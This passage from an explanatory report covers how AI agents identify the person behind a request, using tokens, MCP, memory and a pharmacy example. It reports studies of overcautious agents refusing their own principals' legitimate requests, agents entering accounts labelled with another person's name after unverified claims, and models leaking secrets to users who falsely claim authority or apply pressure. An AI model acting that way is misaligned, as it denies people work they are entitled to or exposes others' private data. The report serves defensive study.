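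EnsembleLink matched or beat both fuzzylink and fastLink, a program based on the older statistical approach, in tests on the names of people, cities, organisations and political parties. This is good evidence that it can handle messy names, but weaker evidence about the pharmacy's problem, because the tests did not measure the chance of opening the wrong patient's file.

A language model should mainly reduce missed matches. It may recognise "Beth Dolan" as the Elizabeth Dolan on file, or see that somebody has typed a surname into the box for a first name. But if two women called Ruth Dolan were born on the same day, the model can't tell them apart by name and birth date, so it can't prevent a false match. Fellegi and Sunter noted in 1969 that two people can have identical records simply because the records contain too few details. A more capable model would still need another detail to distinguish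 them.

A model that tolerates too many differences between records could even add false matches. Treating birth dates one day apart as a typing error is sensible if the rest of the record agrees, but the dates might belong to two cousins. A model might also treat "Jr." and "Sr." as a trivial difference in wording when it is the only difference between a father's record and his son's.

The error rate also depends on the share of people who appear in both lists. Enamorado, Fifield and Imai, who developed fastLink, found that it made more errors when the overlap between two lists fell from 50% to 20%, as Goel and colleagues report. A test set in which most names have a match will therefore understate the error rate of a matcher whose real users often have no record to find.

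### What a single search result is worth

When an agent looks up a customer and gets one record back, that record may belong to someone else. The risk depends on whether the customer has a record at all, which the search result doesn't show.

In the example with a million patients, the odds of 47 to 1 applied to one matching record considered alone. Learning that no other record matched is further evidence. If Dolan is definitely on file, a single match can be wrong only if her own record fails to agree (about 9% of the time) and exactly one stranger's record agrees (about 2% of the time), and the two rarely happen together. But if she is not on file, every match is wrong.

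| Search on surname, date of birth and sex among a million patients | Surname shared by 1 in 1,000 | Surname shared by 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The person is on file: odds that a single match is right | About 530 to 1 | About 53 to 1 |
| The person is not on file: chance of getting a single match anyway | About 2% | About 16% |

So about one in six newcomers with a common surname would be mistaken for an existing patient. Adding a first name would cut that figure sharply, but a file of a hundred million people would raise it again, since namesakes with the same birth date are common in a file that large. The agent usually can't tell which row applies, because someone who writes "I'm Ruth Dolan, can you check my prescription?" may be a patient of a different chain who has mixed up the two chains.

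If the search tool returns only the best match, the agent can't see that a second Ruth Dolan scored almost as high. The agent might also trust a file because it is labelled "customer record", as with the mislabelled logins in *Whose Credential Is It?* A more useful tool would return every plausible record and show which fields agreed, disagreed or were missing. It should also be able to return no match, which is the correct answer for a newcomer.

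The pharmacy then needs separate limits for the two errors, because they hurt different people. If the agent is about to discuss a prescription, a false match reveals another patient's medicine, while a missed match means Dolan has to answer an extra question. A very strict limit on false matches makes sense there, even if many real patients fall in the middle band. If the pharmacy is checking whether a new drug interacts dangerously with one she already takes, a missed match is worse. The software could then alert a pharmacist to a possible match, as long as it neither merges the files nor tells the person texting what is in them.

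For someone in the middle band, the agent should ask for a detail it can't infer from the ones it already has. Her sex adds almost nothing once the agent has her first name, and her address won't distinguish her from a twin she lives with. The prescription number on her last bottle would rule out a namesake who lives elsewhere, though a twin in the same home could read it too.

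## What do login and delegation standards prove about the person behind a request?

In October 2026, several of the largest US banks were finding AI agents in customers' accounts and often could not tell whether the customer was directing them. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an Axios article, that the customer had usually given the agent a username and password, which most banks forbid. One bank executive said it was hard to tell agents apart, or to know whether the customer had invited an agent or it had got in by itself.

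The report relies on unnamed sources and doesn't give the number of accounts. Those sources said Morgan Stanley had begun blocking outside agents, but its spokesperson said the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". Both statements could be true if the agents had their users' permission. The sources also described agents that seemed to act without instructions, which is difficult to assess when a bank can't tell whether a customer is directing an agent.

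### Borrowed logins and delegated access

An agent that logs in to a bank with its customer's password gives the bank the same evidence as the customer would. Kalyanasundaram's *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents* lists the consequences: the bank can't tell the agent's actions from the customer's in its logs, the agent can do everything the customer can no matter how small its task, and the customer has to change the password to shut the agent out.

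With delegated access, the agent has its own credential and a token that records the customer's consent. The bank can let the agent read balances but not move money, and can cut it off without affecting the customer's login. Mills reports that most banks already allow read-only access or are moving towards it, as they did for budgeting programs such as Quicken. According to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, the broker Robinhood goes further and gives agents separate accounts with their own funds, spending limits and an off switch, though the customer bears the risk.

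*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) is a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains the OpenID Connect login standard. It calls an agent's use of a customer's login "impersonation" and argues that delegation should replace it. The term is a little misleading, since the customer has agreed to that use. The paper also points out that an agent can avoid delegation entirely by operating a website through the screen, as a person would.

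Some agents identify themselves to websites. According to the Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its web requests so that a site can confirm they came from that agent. This helps a bank recognise agents that sign, but an agent that doesn't can still look like a customer's browser.

Delegation therefore lets the bank distinguish the customer from the software, but whether the customer is the right person depends on how the agent got its token.

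### How an agent gets its own token

Most delegated access uses OAuth, a standard that lets one program have limited access to an account held elsewhere. Suppose Ruth Dolan wants the pharmacy's agent to check whether her insurance covers a new drug. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft written for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, recommend a procedure that would work like this:

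1. The agent sends Dolan's browser to the insurer's authorisation server, along with a request to read her cover.
2. Dolan logs in there, so the agent never sees her password. The draft recommends a login that a fake website can't capture, such as a passkey, which is a private key stored on her device or in her password manager.
3. The server shows her what the agent wants to do, and she approves.
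4. The server sends a one-time code to the agent through her browser. The agent proves its own identity to the server and exchanges the code for an access token.
5. The agent presents the token to the insurer's claims service, which checks it before answering.

A simplified token might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "insurer-login",
  "sub": "member-48213",
  "act": { "sub": "pharmacy-agent" },
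  "aud": "insurer-claims",
  "scope": "coverage:read",
  "exp": 1796465700
}
```

The server signs the token, so any later change to a field would invalidate the signature. The claims service checks the signature and then each field.

| Field | What it contains | What the claims service checks |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` (issuer) | The server that issued the token | Does the service trust this server? |
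| `sub` (subject) | The account that the agent is acting for | Whose cover should it look up? |
| `act` (actor) | The agent | May this agent do this? |
| `aud` (audience) | The service that the token is for | Is the token meant for this service? |
| `scope` | What the agent may do | Does the request stay within it? |
| `exp` (expiry) | A time in seconds, here 10:15 UTC on 5 December 2026 | Has that time passed? |

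The `act` field comes from IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (2020), which lets a program exchange one token for another, often with narrower permissions. Kasselman and colleagues put the agent's name in a different field, `client_id`, and the user's in `sub`. Either way, the service can detect that an agent is acting for member 48213.

The only information the token contains about Dolan is that member number. It doesn't show that the insurer ever checked her passport, or that she was the person who approved the request. OAuth tokens can record when and how the user logged in, and an extension to OpenID Connect lets a login provider state which facts about a person it has verified, and when. An insurer that used both could reject a token based on an old or careless identity check, but the service would still depend on the provider's records.

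### What the Model Context Protocol requires

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI programs to outside data and services. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads a month of the software kits that developers use to build MCP connections. Many of those downloads are probably automatic, so the figure shows that developers use MCP widely but doesn't measure how many people depend on it.

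MCP's first version had no authentication, as South notes. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the current rules, which build on OAuth. An agent must name the server it will use when it asks for a token, and that server must reject any token issued for a different one. Without this rule, a token that Dolan gave to a fitness app for reading her step count might also open her insurance claims, if both services trusted the same login server.

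The rules also encourage agents to start with few permissions. If the pharmacy's agent tries to submit a claim with a read-only token, the server should refuse and list the permissions required. The agent can then ask Dolan to approve them.

However, authorisation is optional in MCP. Tools that run on the user's own computer usually don't follow this procedure and instead use whatever credentials the computer already has. If Dolan's husband uses her laptop, such a tool may well act with her credentials.

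MCP also leaves the workings of the authorisation server to whoever runs it. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, summarises that server's job as answering "who is this and what were they granted". A tool can follow every MCP rule and still serve a stranger, because the protocol doesn't specify how carefully the server must check who the user is.

### Strong logins on weak identity checks

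NIST's digital identity guidelines, known as SP 800-63-4 and revised in 2025, grade identity proofing and authentication separately. Each has three levels.

| Level | Identity proofing | Authentication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The provider validates basic details and takes some steps to link them to the applicant | One factor, such as a password, is enough |
| 2 | The provider collects more evidence and checks it more strictly | The user needs two factors, and the provider must offer a method that resists fake websites |
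| 3 | A trained member of staff attends the check in person, and the provider collects a biometric such as a fingerprint or photograph | The user needs two factors, including a private key that can't be copied off the device, and the method must resist fake websites |

A third scale covers how securely a login provider passes its result to another service. An organisation chooses its level on each scale according to its risks, and some accounts need no identity proofing.

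A service can therefore authenticate a user very reliably without knowing who the user is. Suppose somebody registers at an insurer's website as "Ruth Dolan", with only an email address and a hardware security key. At every later login, the insurer has very good evidence that the same key is being used, but no evidence that the person using it is Ruth Dolan.

If the insurer instead inspects Dolan's passport in person but lets her log in with only a password, her nephew can use the account once he learns the password.

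Weak identity proofing is enough for some services. A note-taking service only has to return notes to whoever wrote them, so it doesn't need the user's legal name, and asking for a passport would harm their privacy for little benefit. But a pharmacy's prescriptions come from doctors and its records describe particular patients, so someone has to establish which patient an account belongs to before the account can open those records. A later login doesn't establish this, however strong it is.

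The proofing level also does not change as the identity check gets older. A provider that checked Dolan's passport in 2021 can still report the same level in 2026, even if she has since given the account to her daughter.

### How much does a valid token prove?

A valid token does not prove that the account still belongs to the intended person. It may not even prove that the account authorised the agent making the request, because many tokens work for anyone who holds them. An attacker who copies one can make requests that look legitimate, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026). Tying the token to a private key that only the agent holds prevents this, if the service checks for the key.

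A token's signature proves that the issuer created the token, but not that the user agreed to it. A company's administrator may approve an agent for all staff. MCP's security rules also warn that when a server passes requests to another company's service, attackers can exploit that server to obtain a token without the user's consent.

The second half of the claim can be too pessimistic. If the insurer checked Dolan's passport when she joined, and she approved the agent this morning with a passkey on her own phone, the token is good evidence that she made the request. The man who has her old phone number can't use her passkey, so he is a danger only if the insurer, or an account that protects the passkey, still accepts codes sent to that number.

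Account recovery often lets an impostor into an account without defeating the usual login, as the thefts of Instagram accounts through Meta's support tool showed. NIST's guidelines allow several ways back in for customers who have lost their passkeys or passwords, including repeating the identity check and using a code sent to a phone number or email address that the provider validated earlier. Many passkeys are also backed up through an Apple or Google account, which has its own recovery process.

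Suppose the stranger who now owns Dolan's old studio domain uses it to recover her insurance account, sets up a new passkey and approves an agent. The new token contains the correct issuer, audience and scope, and its subject is still `member-48213`, because the insurer believes the same customer has returned. The rule that services should recognise users by issuer and subject identifier doesn't help here, because both stay the same when someone takes over an existing account.

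The claims service would be more likely to notice if the insurer told it that somebody had just recovered the account. It could then delay risky requests, such as a payment to a new bank account, while the insurer tries to reach Dolan another way.

### When several people use one account

A shared account causes the same problem without any theft. If Dolan and her husband share one login for the family's insurance, `sub` identifies the account but not which of them approved the agent. He may have agreed to let it read their joint bills without realising that it could also read her medical claims.

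Separate accounts would solve most of this. Dolan's daughter could log in as herself, and the insurer could record that Dolan allows her to handle claims. A token could then contain Dolan's account in `sub` and her daughter's in `act`, since the actor can be a person as well as software. The insurer would know whose claims were at issue and who was asking about them. Many families will probably keep sharing passwords, though, because it takes less effort.

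Agents that serve several people at once are harder to handle. Suppose a team adds an agent to a group chat in which the manager can see salaries and the others can't. If the agent used the manager's token, everyone in the chat would have access to the salaries. It is unclear whether the agent should use the permissions of the person who asked the latest question or only those that everyone in the chat has. OAuth and OpenID Connect were designed for individual users, and South finds no popular protocol for shared agents.

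### Permission that lasts longer than the reason for it

An access token that expires in fifteen minutes gives a thief little time to use it. But if the pharmacy's agent has to check Dolan's cover every month, it needs access when she isn't there to log in. The authorisation server can give it a refresh token, which the agent exchanges for new access tokens without asking her again.

MCP's security rules recommend short-lived access tokens. The rules also require the server to replace refresh tokens regularly for programs that can't keep a secret, such as apps on a user's own computer. If a thief and the agent both try to use the same refresh token, the server can detect the theft.

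None of this checks whether the account still belongs to the same person. The access token the agent gets in December expires in fifteen minutes, but the consent behind it may date from March. A service that checks only the expiry time will keep accepting fresh tokens each month for as long as the refresh token works.

Suppose Dolan's pottery studio has an account with a clay supplier, and her agent reorders clay when stocks are low. She sells the studio and gives the buyer the supplier account. The buyer changes the password, but the agent still has a refresh token, which the supplier may not cancel when the password changes. If the token still works, this stale binding could let Dolan's agent keep reading the buyer's orders and buying clay at the buyer's expense.

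The supplier could avoid this by ending all existing permissions whenever an account changes hands, but it first has to learn of the change. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals standard, which Kasselman and colleagues include among the standards that agents should use, gives login providers and services a common way to tell each other about such changes. One type of message reports that a phone number or email address now belongs to a new user, so an insurer that received one could stop sending recovery codes there. This works only if the company that knows about the change sends the message, and neither Dolan nor the buyer can make it do so.

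For risky requests, the authorisation server can ask the user again. Kasselman and colleagues insist that a "yes" in the agent's own chat window is not authorisation. The agent has to get the approval through the server, which can, for instance, send a notification to an app on the user's phone. This would help against the man with Dolan's old number, because the notification goes to the app registered to her device rather than to the number. Her nephew could still approve the request if he had her phone and could unlock it.

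### When one agent calls another

The insurer might use an agent of its own to answer the pharmacy's question, and that agent might have to ask another company that manages drug benefits. The insurer's agent can exchange the token it received for one that works at the benefits company. The new token still has `member-48213` as its subject, and its `act` field now contains one agent inside another:

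```json
"act": {
  "sub": "insurer-agent",
  "act": { "sub": "pharmacy-agent" }
}
```

Under the IETF's token exchange standard, the outer name in a token identifies the agent making the current request, and the inner name identifies the previous agent. Of these agents, a service considers only the current one when deciding whether to allow the request. The earlier names are there for information.

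This format records the chain, but companies can still handle it differently. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, point out that the standard has no shared rules for preserving, extending, disclosing or validating the chain. They propose six versions, some of which reveal the whole chain and others only part of it or just the current agent. Another draft, the IETF's *OAuth Actor Profile* (2026), standardises how tokens describe the agent but leaves each organisation to decide which agents may act for which users.

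MCP forbids a server from passing on the token it received, so the server needs a separate token for the next service. This is a sensible protection against theft, but it can also hide the principal. South notes that MCP does not fully standardise how a server proves its identity to the next service, and that many developers write their own solution. If the insurer's server uses its own company account at the benefits company, nothing in the login will identify Dolan.

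A complete chain can still carry a mistake made at its first step. Suppose the pharmacy's agent uses a token for the other Ruth Dolan, whose file it opened by mistake. Each company passes on the same member number, and every signature is valid. The benefits company may treat the match across three systems as confirmation of the patient's identity, even though two of them only copied the number from the first.

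### Identifiers that people control themselves

All these arrangements rely on a company's login server to identify the user. That becomes awkward when an agent deals with another company that doesn't share a login provider with the user's company. Kalyanasundaram argues that the agent should then carry proof that the other company can check for itself.

Decentralised identifiers (DIDs) are one way to do this. Dolan's phone would create a pair of cryptographic keys and keep the private one. The identifier comes from the public key and belongs to whoever controls the private key (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026, *Who is the 'I' in AI?*). Dolan could then sign a credential stating that the pharmacy's agent may read her cover until 31 March. The insurer would verify her signature and the date, and check a public registry to see whether she had withdrawn the permission.

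An identifier based on Dolan's key has an advantage over a phone number or email address because no phone company or mail provider can reassign it to someone else. She could use the same identifier with several companies, and each could verify what she had allowed the agent to do.

But some DIDs lack this advantage. One common type, `did:web`, relies on a website's domain to publish the public key. If Dolan used her studio's domain and let it lapse, anyone who later registered it could publish a different key and take over the identifier.

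The insurer would also need to know that the key belongs to its member. It might ask Dolan to log in to her existing account and register the key there, or accept a credential from a licensing office that vouches for her. In both cases it relies on an earlier identity check. Ramil and colleagues say people would keep their existing logins, which their framework would link to the agent's new identity. Their security proofs cover tampering with agents, impersonation and expired permissions. If a stranger already controls Dolan's account, the cryptography will link the agent to the stranger as securely as it would to Dolan.

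Dolan could also lose the phone that holds her key. She would then lose her identity unless someone could reset the key, in which case she would again have to trust an account-recovery process.

### Signed payment mandates

Payment companies have a narrower problem, since they mainly need to know whether the customer agreed to a particular purchase. In September 2025 Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, which records that agreement in signed documents called mandates. If the customer is present, they sign a mandate that lists the goods and the price. If they want the agent to buy something later, they sign one that sets conditions, such as a maximum price and a deadline.

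A mandate provides much better evidence of what the customer wanted than a token that permits "payments". If Dolan signs for one electric kiln at $900, the agent can't use that mandate to buy two, and the seller can show afterwards what she approved. Mandates signed in advance are weaker evidence because the agent has to interpret them, and an agent told to buy "a kiln for under $1,000" could easily choose a bad one.

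The signature shows that somebody used the key registered for Dolan. The card company must also have linked that key and the card to her, and kept the link up to date. A thief with her unlocked phone might be able to sign a valid mandate.

Mandates could still prevent some accidental mix-ups. In the test where an agent bought earbuds with another person's saved card, the agent needed only that person's login. A seller who required a mandate signed with the cardholder's key would probably have rejected the purchase, because the agent's user couldn't have produced that signature.

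### What traceable identity would add

Bengio and colleagues make "traceable identity" one of their ten principles for managing agents. When an agent has acted, people should be able to trace the action to that agent, to whoever it was acting for and to the permission it had. Each agent therefore needs a unique identifier that others can verify, and credentials that are limited in time and scope and that the agent can't pass on.

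They recommend that agent developers make each agent carry proof of who authorised it and for what. Organisations that use the agents should manage the credentials and repeat the checks when an agent or its underlying model changes. Cloud companies should tie credentials to the place where the agent is supposed to run, so that a thief can't use them elsewhere.

Agent identifiers would have helped the banks, which could not tell one agent from another, and would help the pharmacy find out which agent changed an address and under whose account. But Bengio and colleagues give three uses for these identifiers: showing others which agent they are dealing with, attributing actions to it afterwards, and supporting intervention when it malfunctions. All three concern the agent, so the pharmacy could trace an address change to Dolan's account and still not know that a stranger had requested it.

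Much of the standards work has the same emphasis and is unfinished. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026), NIST asks basic questions such as what counts as strong authentication for an agent and how organisations should issue and revoke its keys. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. In November, NIST was still collecting comments to help settle the project's scope, according to the project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NIST now writes "SI", for "super intelligence", instead of "AI").

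In *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, Senarath and Dissanayaka (2025) proposed that a consent request should identify the specific agent seeking access, but their IETF draft expired in February 2026. By September, an IETF working group had adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues. Adoption means that the group will develop the draft, but the IETF has not yet approved it. The draft would show services much more clearly which agent is making a request and which account it is acting for, but the insurer would still have to find out whether member 48213 is Ruth Dolan.

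## How much of the identity check can be left to the model?

The pharmacy gets a text from a number it has never seen: "Hi, it's Ruth Dolan, this is my new number. Can you send my tablets to my sister's this month?" The agent's language model could use the message and its information about Dolan to judge whether she wrote it. Or ordinary software could look up the number before the model reads the text, find no account and treat the sender as unknown. The evidence favours letting ordinary software decide what a sender may do, but the model is still useful because it can detect things that such software can't.

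### The case for letting the model judge

The man who has Dolan's old number passes every check based only on the number, but his messages can reveal that he isn't Dolan. He may ask who Ruth is, mention that he got this number last week, or complain about a drug she has never taken. Dolan's daughter may text "Mum's run out again" from her mother's phone. The patient database contains none of this, and nobody could write a rule for every possible phrasing, but a model can interpret a new phrasing the first time it appears.

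A model could also help honest people whom a rule would turn away. If a thief takes her phone, Dolan fails a check on her number whatever she says, but a pharmacist who has served her for years would quickly confirm who she is.

Software checks fail too, as Meta's comparison of email addresses did. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a memory service whose rules barred agents with a low trust level from reading other groups' records. The service identified each agent correctly. But the code that fetched a record by its number checked only which customer organisation the agent belonged to, so it returned records it should have withheld. The developers fixed the fault on 31 May 2026, and none of 36 repeat attempts succeeded.

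### The case for settling it in software

Context is unreliable evidence of identity because the person under suspicion supplies most of it. An impostor can copy Dolan's chatty manner, mention her sister and come back tomorrow with a better story, much as the false Chris did with the agent Ash. Software that looks up an account gives the same answer however the sender phrases the request, and engineers can test it in advance.

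The agent can believe the man if he writes "I've only just got this number", just as it can believe a "no" when it asks whether the number is still Dolan's. But "It's Ruth, this is my new number" is a request for access, so the agent needs evidence from outside the message.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

The constitution that Anthropic published on 21 January 2026 gives the company the most authority over Claude, and operators generally get more trust than users. It says that Claude usually can't verify whom it is talking to, and suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send a message and choose the response that would work best for the whole group. Claude should also be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic.

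Imagining the range of possible senders works well when one answer can suit nearly everybody, as with a question about the maximum safe dose of a painkiller. It works badly for "What am I taking at the moment?", because the right answer depends on who is asking.

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, which ranks instructions in a "chain of command". *Our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, March 2026) says that instructions can come from OpenAI, developers or users, and that when they conflict the model should prioritise "the letter and spirit of higher-authority instructions". In the version dated 27 October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025), a user's message presented as coming from OpenAI normally gets only a user's authority. OpenAI last updated the Model Spec on 18 August 2026. The company's *Model Release Notes* list changes on teenagers, false premises and the model's own limits, but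 none to the ranking of instructions.

Both companies mostly assign authority according to the channel a message arrives through. This protects well against a user who claims to be the developer, because software decides which channel the text goes into. But it can't distinguish Dolan from the man across town, since both write to the pharmacy as users. The models also don't follow these documents perfectly. Anthropic warned that Claude's outputs "might not always adhere to the constitution's ideals", and OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec.

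### How models respond to false claims and pressure

Researchers have described these problems more often than they have tested remedies. In *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 studies of assistants built around one user that came to involve other people. They found 118 risks. Somebody had built or tested a remedy for only 32 of them, and another 70 had only proposed remedies. These counts reflect what researchers have studied and don't measure how often things go wrong in use.

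*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test of claimed authority. The researchers put 26 models in charge of confidential material, such as a salary database, and told each model which users could see it. Simulated users then talked to the model for up to ten rounds. In some versions, users without permission falsely claimed to have it, applied pressure or played a role. The researchers scored each model out of 100 for withholding material from users without permission, and separately for helping users who had it.

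| Model | Withholding | Helping |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3 | 97.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol kept almost every secret, partly by being unhelpful to people who were entitled to an answer. GLM-5.3 did fairly well at both keeping secrets and helping those people, and newer models may do better. But even a 2% failure rate would be a problem for a pharmacy with a million patients, and attackers can try repeatedly.

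The scores also depended on the length of the conversation and who else was in it, neither of which should matter. Claude Sonnet 5 started at 99.7 for withholding and fell to 91.1 by the tenth round, so a single-message test would have made it look much safer than it was. GPT-5.2 leaked nothing while legitimate users were in the conversation, but it leaked in 32% of conversations when alone with the same attacker. Claude Sonnet 4.5, however, leaked less when alone with the attacker. A pharmacy's agent usually talks to one person at a time, so results from group conversations may not apply to it.

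In these tests, each message was labeled with the sender's correct name, and only the claims of permission were false. The pharmacy has a harder task because its software may attach the wrong name to a message.

A model given better information about identity may not use it well. In a separate task, where users gave conflicting instructions, Yang and colleagues gave four models an authenticated list of who everyone was and whose instructions took priority. Accuracy rose by 7.3 points for Qwen3-30B and fell by 5.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the changes for the other two were within the margin of error. The researchers conclude that organisations need authorisation checks outside the model.

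Pressure can also come from someone who doesn't pretend to be the principal. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested agents that deal with another party on their principal's behalf. In one scenario, an agent sells a car for an owner who would secretly accept $12,000, and the buyer pushes the agent to reveal that minimum. Of 13 models, nine failed in fewer than 20% of cases on average. Three failed in 54% to 75%, almost always because they refused things their own principal had legitimately asked for.

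Li and Shi then wrote a set of loyalty rules, one of which told the agent to treat the other party as a stranger whose credentials it could not verify. This led to a new error, with the agent sometimes mistaking its principal for the stranger. In 12 trials designed to provoke the mistake, the agent refused the principal's request nine times. Adding a one-line label to each message, stating whom the agent was talking to, cut the refusals to three, and the label worked even when the other party tried to fake one.

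Twelve trials are very few, and the other party was a language model rather than a determined human. Li also works for Pine AI, which sells agents that negotiate by phone. Still, the label is easy to add, because the software that delivers a message already knows which channel it came through.

Labels have to come from a more reliable source than the conversation. In tests by So and colleagues, writing the owner's name beside each stored login prevented nearly all misuse. But when the prompt also included an unverified claim pointing the agent to an account labelled with someone else's name, one model entered that account in nine of ten runs and another in eight. Neither did so without the claim.

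Telling a model to use only the requester's own logins helped less than putting names on the logins did. When the logins had no names, the instruction cut misuse from 31 to 13 of 35 runs for DeepSeek Flash, but only from 31 to 25 for Claude Sonnet 5.

### How memory passes a mistake on

An agent's software often has a model summarise each conversation as a few short facts, which the software stores and later retrieves when they seem relevant. Suppose Dolan tells the pharmacy's agent that she is trying for a baby, which matters because some epilepsy drugs can harm a foetus. The software files this under her phone number. A year later the man across town, who now has that number, texts the agent, and it asks him whether he is still trying for a baby. Even if Dolan had kept the number, her teenage son might have learned that she was trying for a baby by borrowing her phone.

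The agent can also mistake the man's information for Dolan's. If the man mentions that he is allergic to penicillin, the agent may add the allergy to its information about Dolan.

His replies can also make old facts look current. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a loop in which an agent repeats or presupposes something about a user, and the user's answer strengthens the stored profile. For example, the agent might ask the man whether his tablets still make him drowsy. He takes hay fever pills, so he says "a bit", and the agent treats that as new confirmation of a side effect Dolan reported two years ago.

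A stored fact can lose its owner's name even when the software identified the speaker correctly. *Entity-Collision* (2026) reports a bug in a memory system that stored each user's messages under that user's name. When a model condensed the messages into facts, the software left the owner field blank, and the system treated facts without an owner as shared by everyone. A private note that Alice was meeting Mallory at three o'clock would have become available to every user. The developers found the bug before it exposed any outside user, and fixed it with one line of code.

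Other systems have failed for equally ordinary reasons. A program called AgentMemory did not keep users apart in tests for *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Benchmark for LLM Memory Retrieval* (2026). According to a later bug report, its shared search function had left out a filter. Chen and colleagues describe an app designed for one person that somebody put on a shared server. Two people used it in separate sessions, but both sessions relied on a temporary store that did not distinguish between them.

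*MemArena* (2026) measured leakage on a larger scale. It asked memory systems for an owner's protected facts on behalf of people who should not receive them, without stating in the prompt which facts were off limits. The systems revealed the secret in 1,273 of 5,475 cases, or 23%. The remaining cases were not all refusals. In the one system whose searches the researchers could check in detail, the conversation that held the answer was missing from the top ten results for 77% of the questions. Some secrets may have stayed safe only because the system couldn't find them, in which case it would leak more if its search improved.

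Keeping users' memories apart is fairly simple if the software knows whose they are. The survey of memory security cites experiments with synthetic users in which any one of three measures could stop memories from leaking between them: giving each user a separate store, filtering searches by owner, or checking who owned the results before the model saw them.

Sorting the memories by owner later is much harder. So and colleagues gave a language model a list of users and asked it which user owned each of a set of unnamed logins. It identified 69% of the owners, but none when the usernames were phone numbers. Each note therefore has to include its owner's account, not a phone number, from the start, because whoever got Dolan's number next would get all the memories filed under it.

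### A division of labour for the pharmacy

The pharmacy could combine the two positions as follows:

1. **Software identifies the account.** When a text arrives, the software looks up the number and attaches an account ID, along with how and when the pharmacy last verified the link. It puts these in a field that the sender can't write to. If it has no link that it can rely on, it marks the sender as unknown.
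2. **The model works out what the sender wants.** It can call a tool that changes a delivery address, but it can't choose whose address to change. The tool takes the account ID from the software's field.
3. **The tool checks permission.** It refuses anything that the ID does not allow. An unknown sender can ask about opening hours but can't open a file.
4. **Memory follows the account.** The software stores each note under the account ID, copies the ID to every summary of that note, and searches only within that account. It keeps notes from an unknown sender in a temporary store, and deletes them if nobody establishes who the sender was.
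5. **The model may raise a doubt.** The software then treats the sender as unknown until they pass a check. The model can't withdraw the doubt or waive the check, however good the sender's explanation is.

In the last step, the model can flag a doubtful identity but can't grant access, because wrongly trusting someone could do much more harm than wrongly doubting them. If the model flags the real Dolan by mistake, she loses a few minutes. An impostor who fools the model still gains nothing.

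When Dolan texts from her new number, the software marks her as unknown. The model understands that she has changed phones and asks her to log in to her account and add the number. It doesn't mention her tablets or confirm that she is a patient. Once she has logged in, the software links the number to her account, and the model can help with the delivery to her sister's.

The man with her old number is harder to detect, because the software may still label his texts with Dolan's ID. If he asks who Ruth is, the model can flag a possible mismatch and cut off his access immediately. But if he only asks when his order will come, nothing in the message suggests a mismatch, and the tools will process his request under Dolan's ID. The model is a useful backup, but it can't make up for never checking whether a number still belongs to the person it's linked to.

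Chen and colleagues describe two similar systems that tie each user's identity and authority to permission records or to a separate agent with limited access. But they found no demonstration that such controls reliably stop an agent from taking a consequential action based on an invalid approval.

### What it costs in usefulness

Some honest people will have to wait. If Dolan's phone is stolen on a Friday night and she can't log in, the agent won't redirect her delivery, even if her messages would convince anyone who read them. The pharmacy needs staff who can handle such cases and have a proper way to check the customer's identity. Otherwise, an impostor will ask for a human to get around the agent's check.

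A model that challenges too many real patients would make things worse. The three models that failed Li and Shi's tests mostly by refusing their own principals would be poor choices for this job. The pharmacy should measure how often the model challenges real patients before letting it lock them out.

Stricter memory also has drawbacks. In So and colleagues' tests, each model completed three to five fewer tasks out of 35 when notes named the owner in a sentence, even if the memory contained only the user's own logins. In another test, a filter that kept only notes attributed to the requester eliminated misuse but left the memory empty in at least 44 of 60 tasks. Most of the notes it removed belonged to other people, so this is less of a problem than it sounds.

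Keeping people's information apart also weakens privacy in one way, because the software has to keep more records of who said what. Chen and colleagues warn that this makes passing remarks easier to trace to a person.

### One account, several people

The arrangement works worst when a household shares an account, because the login has the same ID no matter who is using it. If Dolan shared a login with her husband, the tools would let him see her prescriptions, and the memory would mix his remarks with hers.

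According to Chen and colleagues, people who share accounts with AI assistants already adapt by leaving out sensitive details, deleting their histories or moving to private accounts. That may be harmless with a recipe assistant, but a patient who hides a drug from the pharmacy could miss a warning about a dangerous combination.

On a phone line, software can try to recognise each speaker's voice and keep a separate profile for each. Chen and colleagues cite systems that do this. One risk that had come up in shared assistants was that a user could pass as another with a similar voice, and they found no test of whether voice recognition would prevent this there. Text messages contain even less evidence of the user's identity than voice calls do.

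The model can help a little by flagging doubt about who is writing, for example when a message says "my wife's tablets haven't come". The software can then hide Dolan's medical notes for the rest of the conversation and store the remark as coming from an unidentified member of the household. Chen and colleagues recommend keeping such uncertainty on record so that the system doesn't merge several people into one. Without separate logins, though, a husband who texts as his wife and makes no slip will get past both the software and the model.

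## When should an agent check again before it acts?

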